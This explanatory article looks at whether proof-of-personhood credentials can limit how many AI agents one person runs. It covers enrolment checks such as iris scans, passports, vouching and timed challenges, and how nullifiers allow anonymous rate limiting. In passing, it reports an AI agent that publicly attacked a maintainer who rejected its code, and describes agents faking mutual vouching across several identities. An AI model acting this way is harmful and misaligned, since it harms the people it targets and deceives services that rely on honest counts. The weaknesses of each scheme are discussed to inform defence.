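# Proof of personhood and how many AI agents one person can run

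## What proof of personhood means and how it could limit AI agents

Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an online account or request belongs to a distinct human being. One form, a digital personhood credential, lets people show a website that they are real and have not already signed up, without revealing who they are. Early designs were meant to make votes and handouts fair in cryptocurrency networks. More recently, researchers and companies have proposed using such credentials to control AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that act online over many steps with little supervision. They reason that if a person can get only a few credentials, and every agent has to show one that belongs to its owner, then nobody can run an unlimited number of agents.

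### One person posing as many

An online shop shows a star rating for each kettle it sells, averaged over customer accounts. A seller can raise a kettle's rating by opening fifty accounts and leaving a glowing review from each. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack: one party poses as many to gain extra influence or resources in a system that allocates them per participant. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that outsourced teams already manipulate product scores this way by hand. It also describes how an AI agent could register four identities and have the first three report good dealings with the fourth, so that the fourth looks like a well-liked trading partner to a stranger who looks it up.

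The term "Sybil attack" dates from 2002, when Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* distinguished an entity (whoever is really at the other end) from the identities under which it appears. The paper showed that such attacks are practically always possible unless a central authority vouches for the match between entities and identities. They affect public institutions as well as shops. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission's consultation on net neutrality, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), the paper that gave these credentials their current definition.

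Running fifty fake reviewer accounts used to require people to complete fifty sign-ups and write the reviews. Adler and colleagues argue that this dependence on human labour limited both the scale and the quality of deception. Software that can fill in the forms, answer the confirmation emails, write in fifty voices and reply to customers' questions removes most of that labour. Anyone can also copy a model file or an access key indefinitely, and *AI Identity* (2026) points out that no cryptographic test can tell the copies apart. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) puts the cost of duplicating an agent's capabilities at close to zero. Running the copies still costs something, but writing a product review takes little computing. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta calls the result "Sybil collapse", in which one human can run a thousand convincing agents, and comment dockets, ratings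 and petitions stop working because they assume that people can be counted.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026, gives a rough idea of how many agents one person might run. It advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz found its database open to anyone and counted about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each (*Hacking Moltbook*). The site had no rate limit, so anyone could register millions more agents with a simple loop. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported the site's own total as more than 1.6 million.

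The ratio is less reliable than it looks. The site could not tell an agent from a person using a script, so some of the "agents" may have been people. The 17,000 are owner accounts, and nobody had checked that each belonged to a different person. If some people held several accounts, the true number of agents per person was higher, but nobody can say by how much because the site had no way to count people.

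### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A website that worries about bots might want to know any of four things, and the tools for them are different.

For two decades, the usual test of whether a user was human was the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people could do more easily than machines. Early versions showed distorted letters, later ones used a checkbox that scored mouse movements in the background, and then came versions that scored behaviour invisibly. CAPTCHAs no longer separate people from machines well. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) recounts that by 2010 attackers could buy human solutions for as little as a dollar per thousand, and a program now passes every challenge of one widely used version in no more attempts than a person needs. Agents still fail some newer tests, which require a realistic trace of actions. But even a CAPTCHA that no machine could pass would not have protected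 the kettle rating, because one seller can solve fifty of them.

Proof of personhood is a way to check whether someone is a distinct human. For example, a shop could use it to check that a person reviewing a kettle has not already reviewed it, without needing the person's name.

Identity systems, such as passports, national identity cards and a bank's request for a selfie with a driving licence, establish which human someone is. Estonia's identity card, for example, lets citizens sign contracts online and shows which citizen signed. Identity checks can also establish distinctness, because a shop that keeps a register of names can tell when the same person returns, but they collect far more information than the shop needs. They have also become less reliable. Adler and colleagues report that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding what appears to be a licence.

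Authorisation concerns the permissions that somebody has given to a program, for example to read a calendar but not to spend money. An agent can have valid permissions from an owner who is secretly running four hundred others. An agent with one real, unique owner can also do something that the owner never allowed.

A case that DiResta describes raises all four at once. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a popular charting program, and one of its maintainers, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh personally. It was fairly clear all along that Rathbun was a bot. A personhood credential could have shown that a real person was behind it, and perhaps whether the same person was running other agents on the site. It would not have identified that person to Shambaugh or shown whether they had asked for the blog post or merely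 failed to prevent it.

### What a personhood credential does

The issuer, which might be a government, a company or a community, checks a person and gives them the credential. This process is called enrolment, and the person who receives the credential is the holder. A service is the website, platform or interface that later asks for the credential (technical documents say "relying party"). When the holder sends an agent to act for them, the holder is that agent's principal. Most people do not run agents on their own machines, so there is usually also an agent host, the company that runs the model or the agent for the user and can therefore see and count what is running.

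The holder can prove to a service that they have a credential without handing it over. They do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For example, suppose someone draws a red card from an ordinary pack of 52 and wants to prove its color to a friend without showing it. She keeps it face down and lays out 26 black cards from the rest of the pack. A pack has only 26 black cards, so hers must be red, but the friend can't tell whether it is a heart or a diamond. In a typical personhood system, the statement is "I hold a secret that this issuer has signed." The holder's phone computes the proof, and the chance of producing a valid one without such a secret is small enough to ignore. The service checks the proof against the issuer's public key without seeing the secret or the signature. The proof can also include a code, called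 a nullifier, that repeats if the same credential is used again for the same purpose.

Adler and colleagues set two requirements that a system must meet before it counts as a personhood credential system at all.

The first is a credential limit, meaning each issuer gives at most one credential to each eligible person. The issuer needs an effective way to check at enrolment whether the person already has one. Credentials must also expire, or holders must re-authenticate periodically, so that a sold or stolen credential does not work forever. The limit applies per issuer, so someone who qualifies with three issuers can hold three credentials. The paper favours having multiple issuers over a single issuer for the whole world.

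The other requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service. A forum and a shop can each recognise a returning user, but they cannot work out from the credential that two users are the same person, even if they pool their records with the issuer's. The issuer stores as little as it can about who enrolled, and by default learns nothing when a holder uses the credential. These protections cover only the credential, so websites can still track people through their browsers.

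An anonymous forum needs both the pseudonym and the issuer's limit. The pseudonym lets the forum detect when someone uses the same credential to open a second account, and the limit stops that person from simply getting more credentials to open more accounts. The forum can therefore allow each person one account, or three, and keep banned members out without learning anyone's name.

The parts of the 2024 proposal already existed. Anonymous credentials, which let people prove one fact about themselves without revealing anything else, come from cryptographic research in the 1980s. Maria Borge and colleagues proposed the name "proof of personhood" in 2017 for a scheme built on "pseudonym parties", where people gather in person at a set time. Since nobody can be in two places at once, each person leaves with one anonymous token. The name was a play on "proof of work" and "proof of stake", which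 cryptocurrency networks use to allocate influence according to computing power or money. The 2024 paper had 32 authors, including DiResta, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and many other places. They chose the broader term "personhood credentials" because existing schemes often had a particular aim, such as distributing a currency, and often tried to cover the whole world with one register, sometimes by scanning bodies. They thought the scale of the problem was unprecedented now that AI could pass for people online.

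### The argument that credentials limit agents

Agents are hard to count directly because an agent has no body or birth certificate, and its copies are identical. *Toward Web 4.0* concludes that proof of personhood does not transfer to agents for this reason, and lists a workable notion of a "unique" agent as an open problem. Counting the people behind the agents avoids this problem.

Several proposals would tie agents to the people they act for. Reid and colleagues recommend two controls against Sybil attacks by agents: at most one root credential per human, and a binding from each agent to its human principal that other agents and infrastructure can see. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials could link several agents to one principal without revealing who the principal is. In Porcelli's design, a person may let a program browse on their behalf, but its visits count against that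 person's quota. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World, the company known for scanning irises, now includes checks on AI agents among its proof-of-human tools.

None of these authors sets out the full argument in steps. Put together, it has five premises.

1. A person can enrol only a bounded number of times.
2. Services can count uses by person.
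3. Every acting agent must show a credential that traces to its principal.
4. Credentials stay with their holders.
5. Issuers, services and agent hosts apply the rules.

Therefore the number of agents that one person can run is bounded.

"Bounded" in premise 1 means that there is some ceiling, known in advance, that extra effort or money will not raise. The ceiling can be higher than one. If services accept credentials from four issuers, and each issuer gives each person only one, a person can hold up to four.

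Under Premise 2, a service must be able to tell from the proofs it receives when requests are backed by the same person's credential. If the limit is ten requests per person, for example, the service must be able to refuse the eleventh. It does not have to know who the person is. The premise also does not say that anyone can add up a person's uses across different services, which unlinkability is meant to prevent.

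In premise 3, "traces" means that a service can match an agent to the same anonymous principal as that principal's other agents, without necessarily learning the principal's name. "Must" means that an agent that shows no proof cannot post, buy, vote or do anything else the rule covers. "Acting" limits the premise to agents that do something outside their own computer.

Premise 4 is that the credential works for the benefit of the person who enrolled. This remains true if that person passes it to their own agent, because the agent acts for them, but not if the credential is sold, lent to someone else or stolen. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on what makes fake identities expensive, applies the same condition to existing systems, stating that their guarantees hold only to the extent that credentials can't be resold, shared or generated by automated agents.

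Under premise 5, each institution has a job. Issuers turn away people who try to enrol twice. Services ask for the credential and enforce the quota when someone reaches it. Agent hosts, who can see how many agents a customer is running, refuse to start agents without a credential behind them or that would take the customer over the limit.

If all five hold, the most agents one person can run is the number of accepted issuers multiplied by the number of agents allowed per credential. With four issuers and five agents per credential, nobody can run more than twenty. "Run" could still refer to the accounts a person's agents hold, the agents running at a given moment, or the actions those agents take.

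## How issuers stop one person from enrolling twice

The argument's first premise is that a person can enrol only a limited number of times. To enforce this, an issuer has to recognise people who come back for a second credential. The evidence it uses to tell people apart, called its root of trust, could be a state document, an eye scan, vouching by existing members, or a test that everybody takes at the same time.

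### Why somebody has to check

Douceur worked out how well a network can tell its participants apart when no authority vouches for them. In his model, computers know each other only through messages, which always arrive. Honest participants present one identity each, and dishonest ones present as many as they can. The model excludes direct physical links between participants, because a link would identify whoever was at the other end. The only direct way to show that two identities belong to different parties is to set a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute.

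Douceur proved several limits on such tasks. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If a puzzle is easy enough for an old phone, a server with the power of 1,000 such phones can enroll 1,000 times. The checker also has to test all identities at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can use one computer to solve the puzzles one after another, under any number of names.

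Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not help much. If a newcomer needs q vouches, q dishonest members can admit as many invented members as they like. Even an attacker with the weakest computer in the network can approach different groups of honest members at different times under different names. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouches required, the attacker can get 100 identities this way.

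A network without an authority can guarantee distinct identities only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they all test everyone at the same time, and an identity needs more vouches than there are cheats in the system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic at large scale.

The proof is about computers, though, and a person has only one body, however much computing power they buy. An issuer that meets people face to face also has the physical link that the model leaves out.

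### State documents

Most states already keep a register of their people, and an issuer can build on it. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could offer one credential to each holder of a tax number. They also point to British Columbia's Person Credential and the European Union's digital identity wallets as related projects.

Passports are a convenient starting point because most modern ones contain a chip with the holder's details and photograph, digitally signed by the state. The applicant holds a phone against the passport, the phone reads the chip, and the issuer's software checks the signature. An image generator that can draw a convincing passport still cannot produce that signature.

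The issuer must decide which passport details to use to recognize a returning applicant. Many countries change the passport number at renewal, so an issuer that relies on the number would give the same person another credential after each renewal, or each time they falsely reported a passport lost and got a new one. Name, nationality and date of birth stay the same at renewal, but two people can share all three, and the issuer would wrongly refuse the second to apply. A change of surname would also let the same person enroll again. A lifelong personal number avoids these problems, if the state assigns one and stores it on the passport's chip.

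A person with three nationalities can enrol three times with an issuer that accepts all three passports. Some states sell citizenship to investors, so people can buy extra enrolments, but this is slow and costs too much to be worthwhile just for posting more product reviews.

A bigger weakness is that the chip proves the passport is genuine but not who is holding it. Someone with several relatives' passports could enrol once with each unless the issuer compares the applicant's face with the photograph. The issuer also inherits any errors in the state's register, and people without documents cannot enrol this way. India's Aadhaar programme, which gives residents a lifelong number, itself relies on biometrics, using fingerprints and iris scans to catch people who register twice.

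### Iris scans

World runs the largest private scheme of this kind. A new user looks into an Orb, a scanning device about the size of a football (Roberts 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of a chapter from the project's white paper, describes the scan. The Orb photographs both eyes in infrared. Software then finds each iris, masks out lashes and eyelids, unrolls the ring into a rectangle, and records its texture as a string of more than 10,000 ones and zeros, called an iris code.

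To compare two codes, the software calculates the share of bits that differ. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. The software tries several rotations and keeps the best fit, which lowers the average for different eyes to 0.45. Two pictures of the same eye generally differ by less than 0.3. In World's tests, the typical difference for the same eye was 0.08 within one session and 0.2 between sessions, which were often weeks apart. The issuer sets a threshold between the two ranges and treats anything below it as the same eye.

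Before accepting a newcomer, the system has to compare their code with every code on file. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024), a paper on doing this privately, describes a process in which the device checks that the eye is live, the server searches for a close match, and the new code joins the database only if there is none. "MPC" is multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold a scrambled share of the data and work out the answer together without any of them seeing the codes. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports that World's system can make 50 million comparisons a second and reveals only "match" or "no match". At that speed, a search through 18 million people takes less than half a second.

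Checking for duplicates requires a searchable record of every enrolled eye to exist somewhere. Roberts writes that the Orb's cryptography does not create a central database of individuals, which is fair if it means that no single party holds a readable list. Regulators in several countries have taken action against World over this kind of data collection.

By July 2026 more than 39 million people had joined World's network and more than 18 million of them had been to an Orb, according to The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup*. A World ID does not always involve an iris scan. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists three levels of check: a selfie, a government document and the Orb. Each company that uses World ID chooses which level to require, and a company that accepts selfies gets none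 of the protection described above.

### How errors grow with the register

An iris check can go wrong in two ways. In a false match, an honest newcomer's code happens to resemble a stranger's, and the issuer turns the newcomer away. In a miss, a returning person's new scan does not resemble their old one closely enough, and they get a second credential, which the check is meant to prevent. An issuer that tries to avoid false matches will cause more misses.

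Let p be the chance of a false match in one comparison and N the number of people enrolled. An honest newcomer must get through N comparisons without a false match, so the chance of a wrongful refusal is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is close to N × p when N × p is small.

If 18 million people are enrolled and the false match rate is one in a billion, for example, the issuer wrongly refuses about 1.8% of honest newcomers. At one in a trillion, it refuses about 0.002%. If the register grows to a billion people, those shares rise to 63% and 0.1%. A person trying to enrol twice only has to avoid matching their own earlier scan, so their chance of success stays the same however large the register gets.

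A growing issuer therefore has a reason to require a closer match before it calls someone a duplicate, but doing so makes it more likely to miss people who enroll again. The US standards institute NIST (2026) measured this effect for one algorithm on a register of 500,000 people. When the algorithm compared one eye per person, cutting false alarms from 1% of searches to 0.1% raised the share of missed duplicates from 1.2% to 11.3%. When it compared both eyes, the same cut raised that share only from 0.51% to 0.61%.

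Error rates also depend on whether the issuer declares a duplicate when either eye matches a stored one or only when both do. WorldDAO lists single-eye error rates for three systems, and the table below applies both rules to those rates for a register of 18 million. The results are illustrative and assume that an error in one eye does not make an error in the other more likely.

| Single-eye rates used | Rule for declaring a duplicate | Honest newcomers refused | Second enrolments missed |
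|---|---|---|---|
| Original iris-code method (false match 1.1 in 10 million, miss 0.014%) | Either eye matches | 98% | Under 0.0001% |
| | Both eyes match | Under 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| NEC's algorithm (false match 1 in 100 million, miss 4.5%) | Either eye matches | 30% | 0.2% |
| | Both eyes match | Under 0.0001% | 8.8% |
| World's cautious early estimate (false match 1 in a million, miss 0.5%) | Either eye matches | Nearly 100% | 0.003% |
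| | Both eyes match | 0.002% | 1% |

WorldDAO concludes that the either-eye rule stops working at a few million users and that a register of billions has to require both eyes to match. A bad scan of either eye is then enough to hide a returning person, so the miss rate, shown in the last column, is about double the single-eye rate. With NEC's figures, roughly one in eleven attempts to enroll again would succeed.

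### How good World's figures are

World publishes a false match rate of 1 in 40 trillion. If that is right, the Orb currently wrongly rejects about one in 2.2 million first-time applicants, and false matches would not be an obstacle even if everyone on Earth were enrolled.

The test that WorldDAO describes can't establish an error rate of one in 40 trillion. The system made no mistakes on 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people. Even if every pair had been an independent trial with two different eyes, a system with a true error rate of one in 800,000 would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes. The 40 trillion figure probably comes from a calculation. The same chapter gives a 1.6 in 10 million chance that two different eyes will differ by less than 0.38, and squaring that to cover both eyes gives 1 in 39 trillion.

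Better evidence comes from outside the company. In *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, Daugman (2005), who invented the iris code, compared 632,500 iris images from a Middle Eastern border-control programme, taken from people of 152 nationalities. The false match rate was below 1 in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds. World's growth is also some evidence of a low false match rate. If the rate were one in a million, enrolling anyone new would have become practically impossible long before the register reached 18 million.

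WorldDAO's own list gives Daugman's method a false match rate about 20,000 times higher than the 2005 result. Both can be correct, because changing the threshold can move the rate by that much. A false match rate doesn't mean much without the miss rate at the same threshold, and World's figure of 1 in 40 trillion comes without one. The miss rate is what matters for how many credentials one person can get.

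If the Orb misses 0.61% of returning people, as the two-eye algorithm did in NIST's stricter setting, and misses are independent, someone would need about 160 visits on average to get a second credential. Getting a third would take about 27,000 visits, because they would have to avoid matching both of their stored scans. Real misses are not independent, since a person with drooping eyelids or an eye injury might be missed repeatedly. Still, collecting a hundred credentials this way would be very laborious, and on this evidence iris matching comes close to enforcing the limit on credentials per person that the premise needs.

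An attacker would have a better chance of enrolling twice with patterned contact lenses or an artificial eye than with their own eyes. These could present a new iris to the Orb on every visit, and a trick that worked once could work many times. WorldDAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale* concedes that no biometric system is fully immune to such attacks, but argues that what matters is how much effort they take. A software fault could also let people enrol repeatedly, however accurate the iris matching was. Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025), an audit for World, formerly called Worldcoin, lists a missing check on one number that "Allows Multiple Sign-Ups". Companies pay for audits to find such faults, so this is no sign that anyone exploited it. A dishonest issuer could also get around accurate iris matching by creating credentials for people who don't exist.

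### Can AI pass as a person at enrolment?

Adler and colleagues base their case for personhood credentials on their claim that AI cannot convincingly mimic a person offline or get past state-of-the-art cryptography.

Requiring people to enrol in person, at an Orb or at a counter with a clerk, keeps AI systems from enrolling themselves, because a language model has no eyes to scan and a clerk would recognise any robot now on the market. Someone who visits an Orb twice is human both times, so issuers need a separate duplicate check to stop them. An AI system can still use a credential if a person enrols and then hands it over.

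Much enrolment happens online, with selfie checks and many document checks done through a phone camera. An attacker can use software to feed generated video into the app in place of the camera's picture. The app may ask the applicant to turn their head or read out a number, but a real-time generator can produce those responses too. In 2024, Adler and colleagues advised standards bodies to reconsider their confidence in selfie checks unsupported by other evidence.

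Selfies are a poor way to catch duplicates even without deepfakes. A good benchmark for face recognition in varied conditions is one false match in 1,000 comparisons. At that rate, an issuer with only 1,000 members would wrongly refuse 63% of newcomers. An attacker with a face generator can also use a new face every time, leaving no duplicate to find. A selfie check alone therefore makes each enrolment slightly harder but doesn't limit how many times one person can enrol.

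If the issuer also checks a passport chip, an attacker can enrol only once for each genuine passport they can get, even if generated video defeats the face comparison every time.

World also checks people by phone camera after enrolment. Roberts describes an app that verifies people on Zoom by comparing their camera image with the encrypted Orb record. A deepfake that defeated this comparison might let a stranger use someone's credential, but it would not create a second one.

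### Vouching by other members

BrightID, an open-source identity network, has members connect with people they know, in person or on a video call, and uses software to examine the pattern of connections. An attacker can create 10,000 accounts and connect them to each other in an afternoon, but connecting them to real members is slower because the attacker has to persuade a real person each time. The fake accounts therefore tend to form a cluster with few links to everyone else, which the software can discount.

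The number of fakes that survive depends on how many real people the attacker can fool or pay. An agent that can keep up a friendly correspondence for weeks and then appear on a video call makes fooling them much easier. The software can require more connections, but this may also exclude honest newcomers, who look a lot like fakes when they have few friends in the network. The iris threshold involves the same trade-off, but nobody has a good measurement of the error rates for connection requirements.

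To join Proof of Humanity, a register on the Ethereum blockchain, an applicant uploads a photograph and a video, pays a deposit and finds an existing member to vouch for them. Anyone then has a few days to challenge the entry, for example as a duplicate. Online jurors settle any dispute, and a successful challenger earns a reward.

Douceur's result implies that a single vouch offers no protection on its own, because one dishonest member can admit another, who can admit the next. The risk of losing their own place discourages members from vouching for fakes. But the scheme mostly depends on volunteers noticing that two videos show the same person, and this check fails if the second video shows a generated face that belongs to no real person.

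WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at scale* compares the available methods and concludes that only biometrics can meet all of its requirements for a worldwide system. World makes biometric scanners, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But vouching does have a real weakness, which Douceur described in 2002, long before deepfakes.

### Everyone at the same moment

The computer scientist Bryan Ford devised pseudonym parties, which apply Douceur's simultaneous test to people's bodies instead of computers. The doors close at a set time, such as noon, before anyone gets a token. Each person has only one body, so Douceur's ρ is exactly one. The issuer stores no biometrics, false matches do not accumulate as membership grows, and an AI model has nothing to imitate.

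All the halls must close their doors at the same moment, or someone could travel from one to another and collect two tokens. In a worldwide scheme, that moment would fall in the middle of the night for some people. If the halls do close together, a person can enrol twice only by going back in through the exit or getting extra tokens from a steward. The main drawback is that everyone has to attend again whenever the tokens expire, and such gatherings have stayed small.

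Idena, a cryptocurrency network, moved the gathering online. All members log in at a set time and have a couple of minutes to solve a batch of picture puzzles. A typical puzzle shows the same four pictures in two different orders, and the member picks the order that tells a sensible story. A person can work on only one batch at a time, so running several accounts is hard, although operators of account pools have paid people to take the test for them. The test relies on the limits of human attention, so it works only while software cannot solve the puzzles. A model that could solve them could take the test for 10,000 accounts at once.

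### The Human Challenge Oracle

*Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, January 2026) proposed making such tests continuous. The scheme divides time into windows, and in each window every account must solve at least one new challenge within seconds to stay active. Each challenge is tied to one account and one window, so nobody can reuse an answer or stockpile answers in advance.

The design assumes that one person can solve at most a fixed number, τ, of challenges per window, and that software rarely solves one in the time allowed. An attacker with m people can then keep at most m × τ accounts active, and needs more people to run more.

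Maleki and colleagues tested four kinds of challenge on 30 volunteers, who did 20 of each, and on several publicly available AI models, which had 100 attempts each.

| Challenge | People who passed | Average time for people | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching distorted pictures | 92% | 6.2 seconds | 12% |
| Short reasoning tasks | 85% | 11.8 seconds | 18% |
| Reading a phrase aloud or moving on request | 100% | 8.1 seconds | About 0% |
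| Following moving targets | 95% | 14.5 seconds | About 0% |

The value of τ depends heavily on timing. If all accounts get their challenges at the same instant and people have 30 seconds to answer, the longest deadline in the experiment, one person who takes 6.2 seconds per challenge can keep four accounts. If the platform spreads the challenges over an hour, the same person can keep about 580. This is Douceur's simultaneity condition again, and the proposal does not specify how long a window lasts.

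The models' 12% success rate is a more serious problem, because the proof treats the contribution of software as negligible. An attacker with 1,000 automated accounts would keep about 120 active in each window with no human help, and could double that by opening another 1,000. An account that fails is inactive only for that window and can try again in the next one. Requiring three correct picture matches in a row would cut the 120 active accounts to about two, if the attempts are independent, but it would also shut out 22% of honest people in each window.

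The scores near zero are limited evidence that these challenges would stop an attacker. The models ran through their standard interfaces, and Maleki and colleagues report that slow responses alone caused a significant share of the failures in several types of challenge. An attacker would use faster models and add a speech synthesiser to say the phrases. The experiment did not test such purpose-built systems, and models have improved since January. Maleki and colleagues accept that the gap could close for any given challenge and propose rotating to new types when it does, which works only as long as new types can be found.

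Even if every assumption holds, m is the number of people an attacker can hire. An attacker can therefore raise m by spending more on wages, while the premise requires a limit that money can't raise. At the 2010 price of a dollar per thousand human CAPTCHA solutions, keeping 1,000 accounts active with one challenge an hour would cost $24 a day. These challenges take longer than typing a distorted word, so the actual cost would be higher, but a seller with a lot of stock might still pay it.

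## How a service can count uses without learning who the person is

The argument's second premise is that services can count how many times each person uses them. For example, a forum that allows each member three posts a day must refuse a fourth without finding out who wrote it. Cryptographers solved the basic problem about twenty years ago, and most current designs use a variation of the same short calculation.

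### A code that repeats

When someone enrols, their phone generates a long random number, s, and keeps it secret. It then runs s through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that nobody can reverse, and sends the result to the issuer. Cryptographers call the result a commitment because it ties the person to s without revealing s. If the person passes the duplicate check, the issuer adds the commitment to a public list.

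To use the credential at a service, the phone computes

N = F(s, service, purpose, period).

F is a pseudorandom function, which means the same inputs always give the same output, but nobody without s can tell the outputs from random numbers. N is the nullifier. For the forum, the other three inputs might be "forum.example", "post" and "5 December 2026". The phone sends N with a zero-knowledge proof that the holder knows a secret whose commitment is on the issuer's list, and that N was computed from this secret and the stated service, purpose and period.

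The forum checks the proof and looks for N among the codes it has already stored for that day. If N is new, the forum accepts the post and stores N; otherwise, it rejects the post. The holder can't produce a different code because F has only one output for those inputs. A made-up secret fails the proof because its commitment is not on the list.

The issuer hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left. With 18 million people enrolled, the phone only has to prove that 25 hashing steps lead from its commitment to that final value, so the proof does not have to go through the whole list.

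A shop that asks the same person for a code gets F(s, "shop.example", ...), which looks unrelated to the forum's. The shop and the forum could match the two codes only if they had s, which the issuer can't give them because it has only the commitment. They can't feasibly guess s because it has far too many possible values. If s were something guessable, such as a passport number, this protection would disappear, because an issuer could run every number on file through F and see which one produced the forum's code.

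A lot also depends on how the service fills in the other inputs, which together make up the scope. IPTF, the Ethereum Foundation's task force on privacy for institutions, warns that a broad scope makes people traceable across services and a narrow one defeats the limit. If a company uses one name for its forum and its shop, it can match members across the two. If it changes the purpose with every request, no code repeats, so nobody reaches the limit. Several agent hosts sharing one limit would have to agree on a common name, and all of them would then see the same code.

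### Three uses and a refused fourth

With one code per person per day, the forum can count to three by itself, but it can also see which posts came from the same member. To avoid this, the phone adds a counter, i:

N = F(s, service, period, i), where i runs from 1 to k.

The proof now also shows that i is between 1 and k, without revealing i. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Jan Camenisch and colleagues, 2006) describes a scheme of this kind. *STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the holder proves that the code comes from their secret, that the counter is under the limit and that the secret belongs to a member.

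Suppose k is 3 and a member called Ana wants to post four times in a day. Real codes are much longer than these.

| Attempt | Counter Ana's phone uses | Code | What the forum does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First post | 1 | 7C1E | Accepts and stores the code |
| Second post | 2 | B05A | Accepts and stores the code |
| Third post | 3 | 2F94 | Accepts and stores the code |
| Fourth post | 1 again | 7C1E | Refuses, because the code is already stored |
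| Fourth post, second try | 4 | D381 | Refuses, because no valid proof exists for a counter above 3 |
| First post next day | 1 | 90AB | Accepts and stores the code |

The forum receives three codes that could have come from three people who posted once each. It has enforced the limit, but it cannot ban Ana for an abusive post, because nothing connects that post to her next one. To ban people, a service needs a code that stays the same between visits, so its members have to accept that it can recognise them.

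The forum also has to keep one complete list of used codes. In a network with many relay servers, Ana could send the same code to two of them before either had told the other it was used. In the scheme by Camenisch and colleagues, reusing a code this way reveals who the holder is. Rate-limiting nullifiers, which the blockchain developer Status Network describes, expose the holder's secret instead. In the simplest version, which allows one message per period, each message reveals one point on a straight line whose height at zero is the secret. Many lines pass through a single point, so one message doesn't reveal the secret, but two are enough to work out the line. If the secret is 7 and the slope is 5, the messages numbered 2 and 3 give 17 and 22, and anyone who sees both can calculate the 7. This is a harsh penalty for someone whose agent has a bug and sends two different messages in one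 period.

Checking zero-knowledge proofs takes more computing than looking up a cookie, and attackers can exploit this by flooding a server with requests. In STAR, Akama and colleagues instead do the counting inside a sealed part of the server's processor. They report about 13,900 requests per second on each processor core, and response times about 28 times faster than those of two proof-based schemes. Users then have to trust the chip to keep their secrets from the server's owner. For a limit of three posts a day, the slower schemes are fast enough. STAR also assumes that nobody can register twice, so it depends on the argument's first premise and does not support it.

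### When someone loses the secret

A person who loses their phone may also lose the secret s. If the issuer refuses a replacement, the person can never again use a service that requires the credential. If the issuer accepts a new secret, every code changes. The person can then post three more times on the forum that day, and a shop that had banned them will treat them as new.

The issuer can delete the old commitment so that the old secret stops working. But it can't tell the forum which codes the old secret produced, because the system is designed to prevent anyone from knowing that.

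Someone who replaces their secret R times in a period can use the service up to k × (1 + R) times. This matters little for a daily limit. A member who falsely reports a lost phone gets six posts that day instead of three, and the issuer can prevent this by activating replacements only when the next day begins. Delaying activation doesn't help with a permanent ban or a one-off payment, because every replacement counts as a new person.

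A backup copy of s would preserve the count, but a thief or a buyer could use the copy too. The alternative is to compute the code from something that stays the same when the phone changes, such as the person's position on the register. But anyone can guess a position, so the calculation needs another secret, which somebody other than the holder has to keep.

### World ID 4.0 and its helper servers

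World took this approach in version 4.0 of its World ID protocol, which it unveiled on 17 April 2026. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes the change as a move from a credential on one device to an account that supports several devices, replacement keys and recovery. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* describes the older design, in which the phone computed each nullifier from the user's private key, so a new key would have produced new nullifiers.

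An account in version 4.0 is an entry in a public registry and can list several keys. World ID's *Crate world_id_primitives*, the documentation for part of its software, defines the nullifier as a one-time code computed from the user, the service and the action. The code in World ID's *world-id-proof 0.8.1* identifies the user by the account's position in the registry. The phone combines this position with the service's number and the name of the action, and signs the result with its private key. The key authorises the request but does not affect the nullifier, so the nullifier should stay the same when the user changes keys.

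Registry positions run from one into the tens of millions. If the nullifier were a plain hash of position, service and action, anyone could compute it for every account in a few minutes and look up which account had voted or posted. To prevent this, World has a group of helper servers add their own secret using an oblivious pseudorandom function, which lets them apply the secret to a number without seeing the number.

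A small version works with remainders after division by 23. Suppose the phone's request comes to 4 and the helpers' secret is 5.

1. The phone picks a random number, say 3, and sends 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18.
2. The helpers raise 18 to the power of 5, which leaves 3, and send that back.
3. The phone raises 3 to the power of 4, which leaves 12. This step cancels the random number, because powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps here and 3 × 4 is one more than 11.

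The answer, 12, is also the remainder for 4⁵, so the helpers have in effect applied their secret to the 4 without seeing it. If the phone picks 7 the next time, the helpers receive 8 and return 16, but the phone still gets 12. It then hashes the 12 to get the nullifier. The real system does the same thing with points on an elliptic curve, where nobody can find the helpers' secret by trial and error.

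World ID adds two proofs to this exchange. The first shows the helpers that the request comes from a key belonging to a registered account. The helpers reply with evidence that they used the right secret, and the phone checks it. The second proof shows the service that the nullifier is correct. Each request also carries the service's signature and an expiry time, which make it harder for one website to collect codes meant for another.

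TACEO, the company that built the helper network, gives another reason for a second secret. If nullifiers depend only on the user's key, anyone who steals the key can recompute every nullifier the user has produced and piece together their history. With helpers, the thief has to ask them for each one. IPTF points out that a thief who controls the user's device can still make these requests, so the helpers have to limit them.

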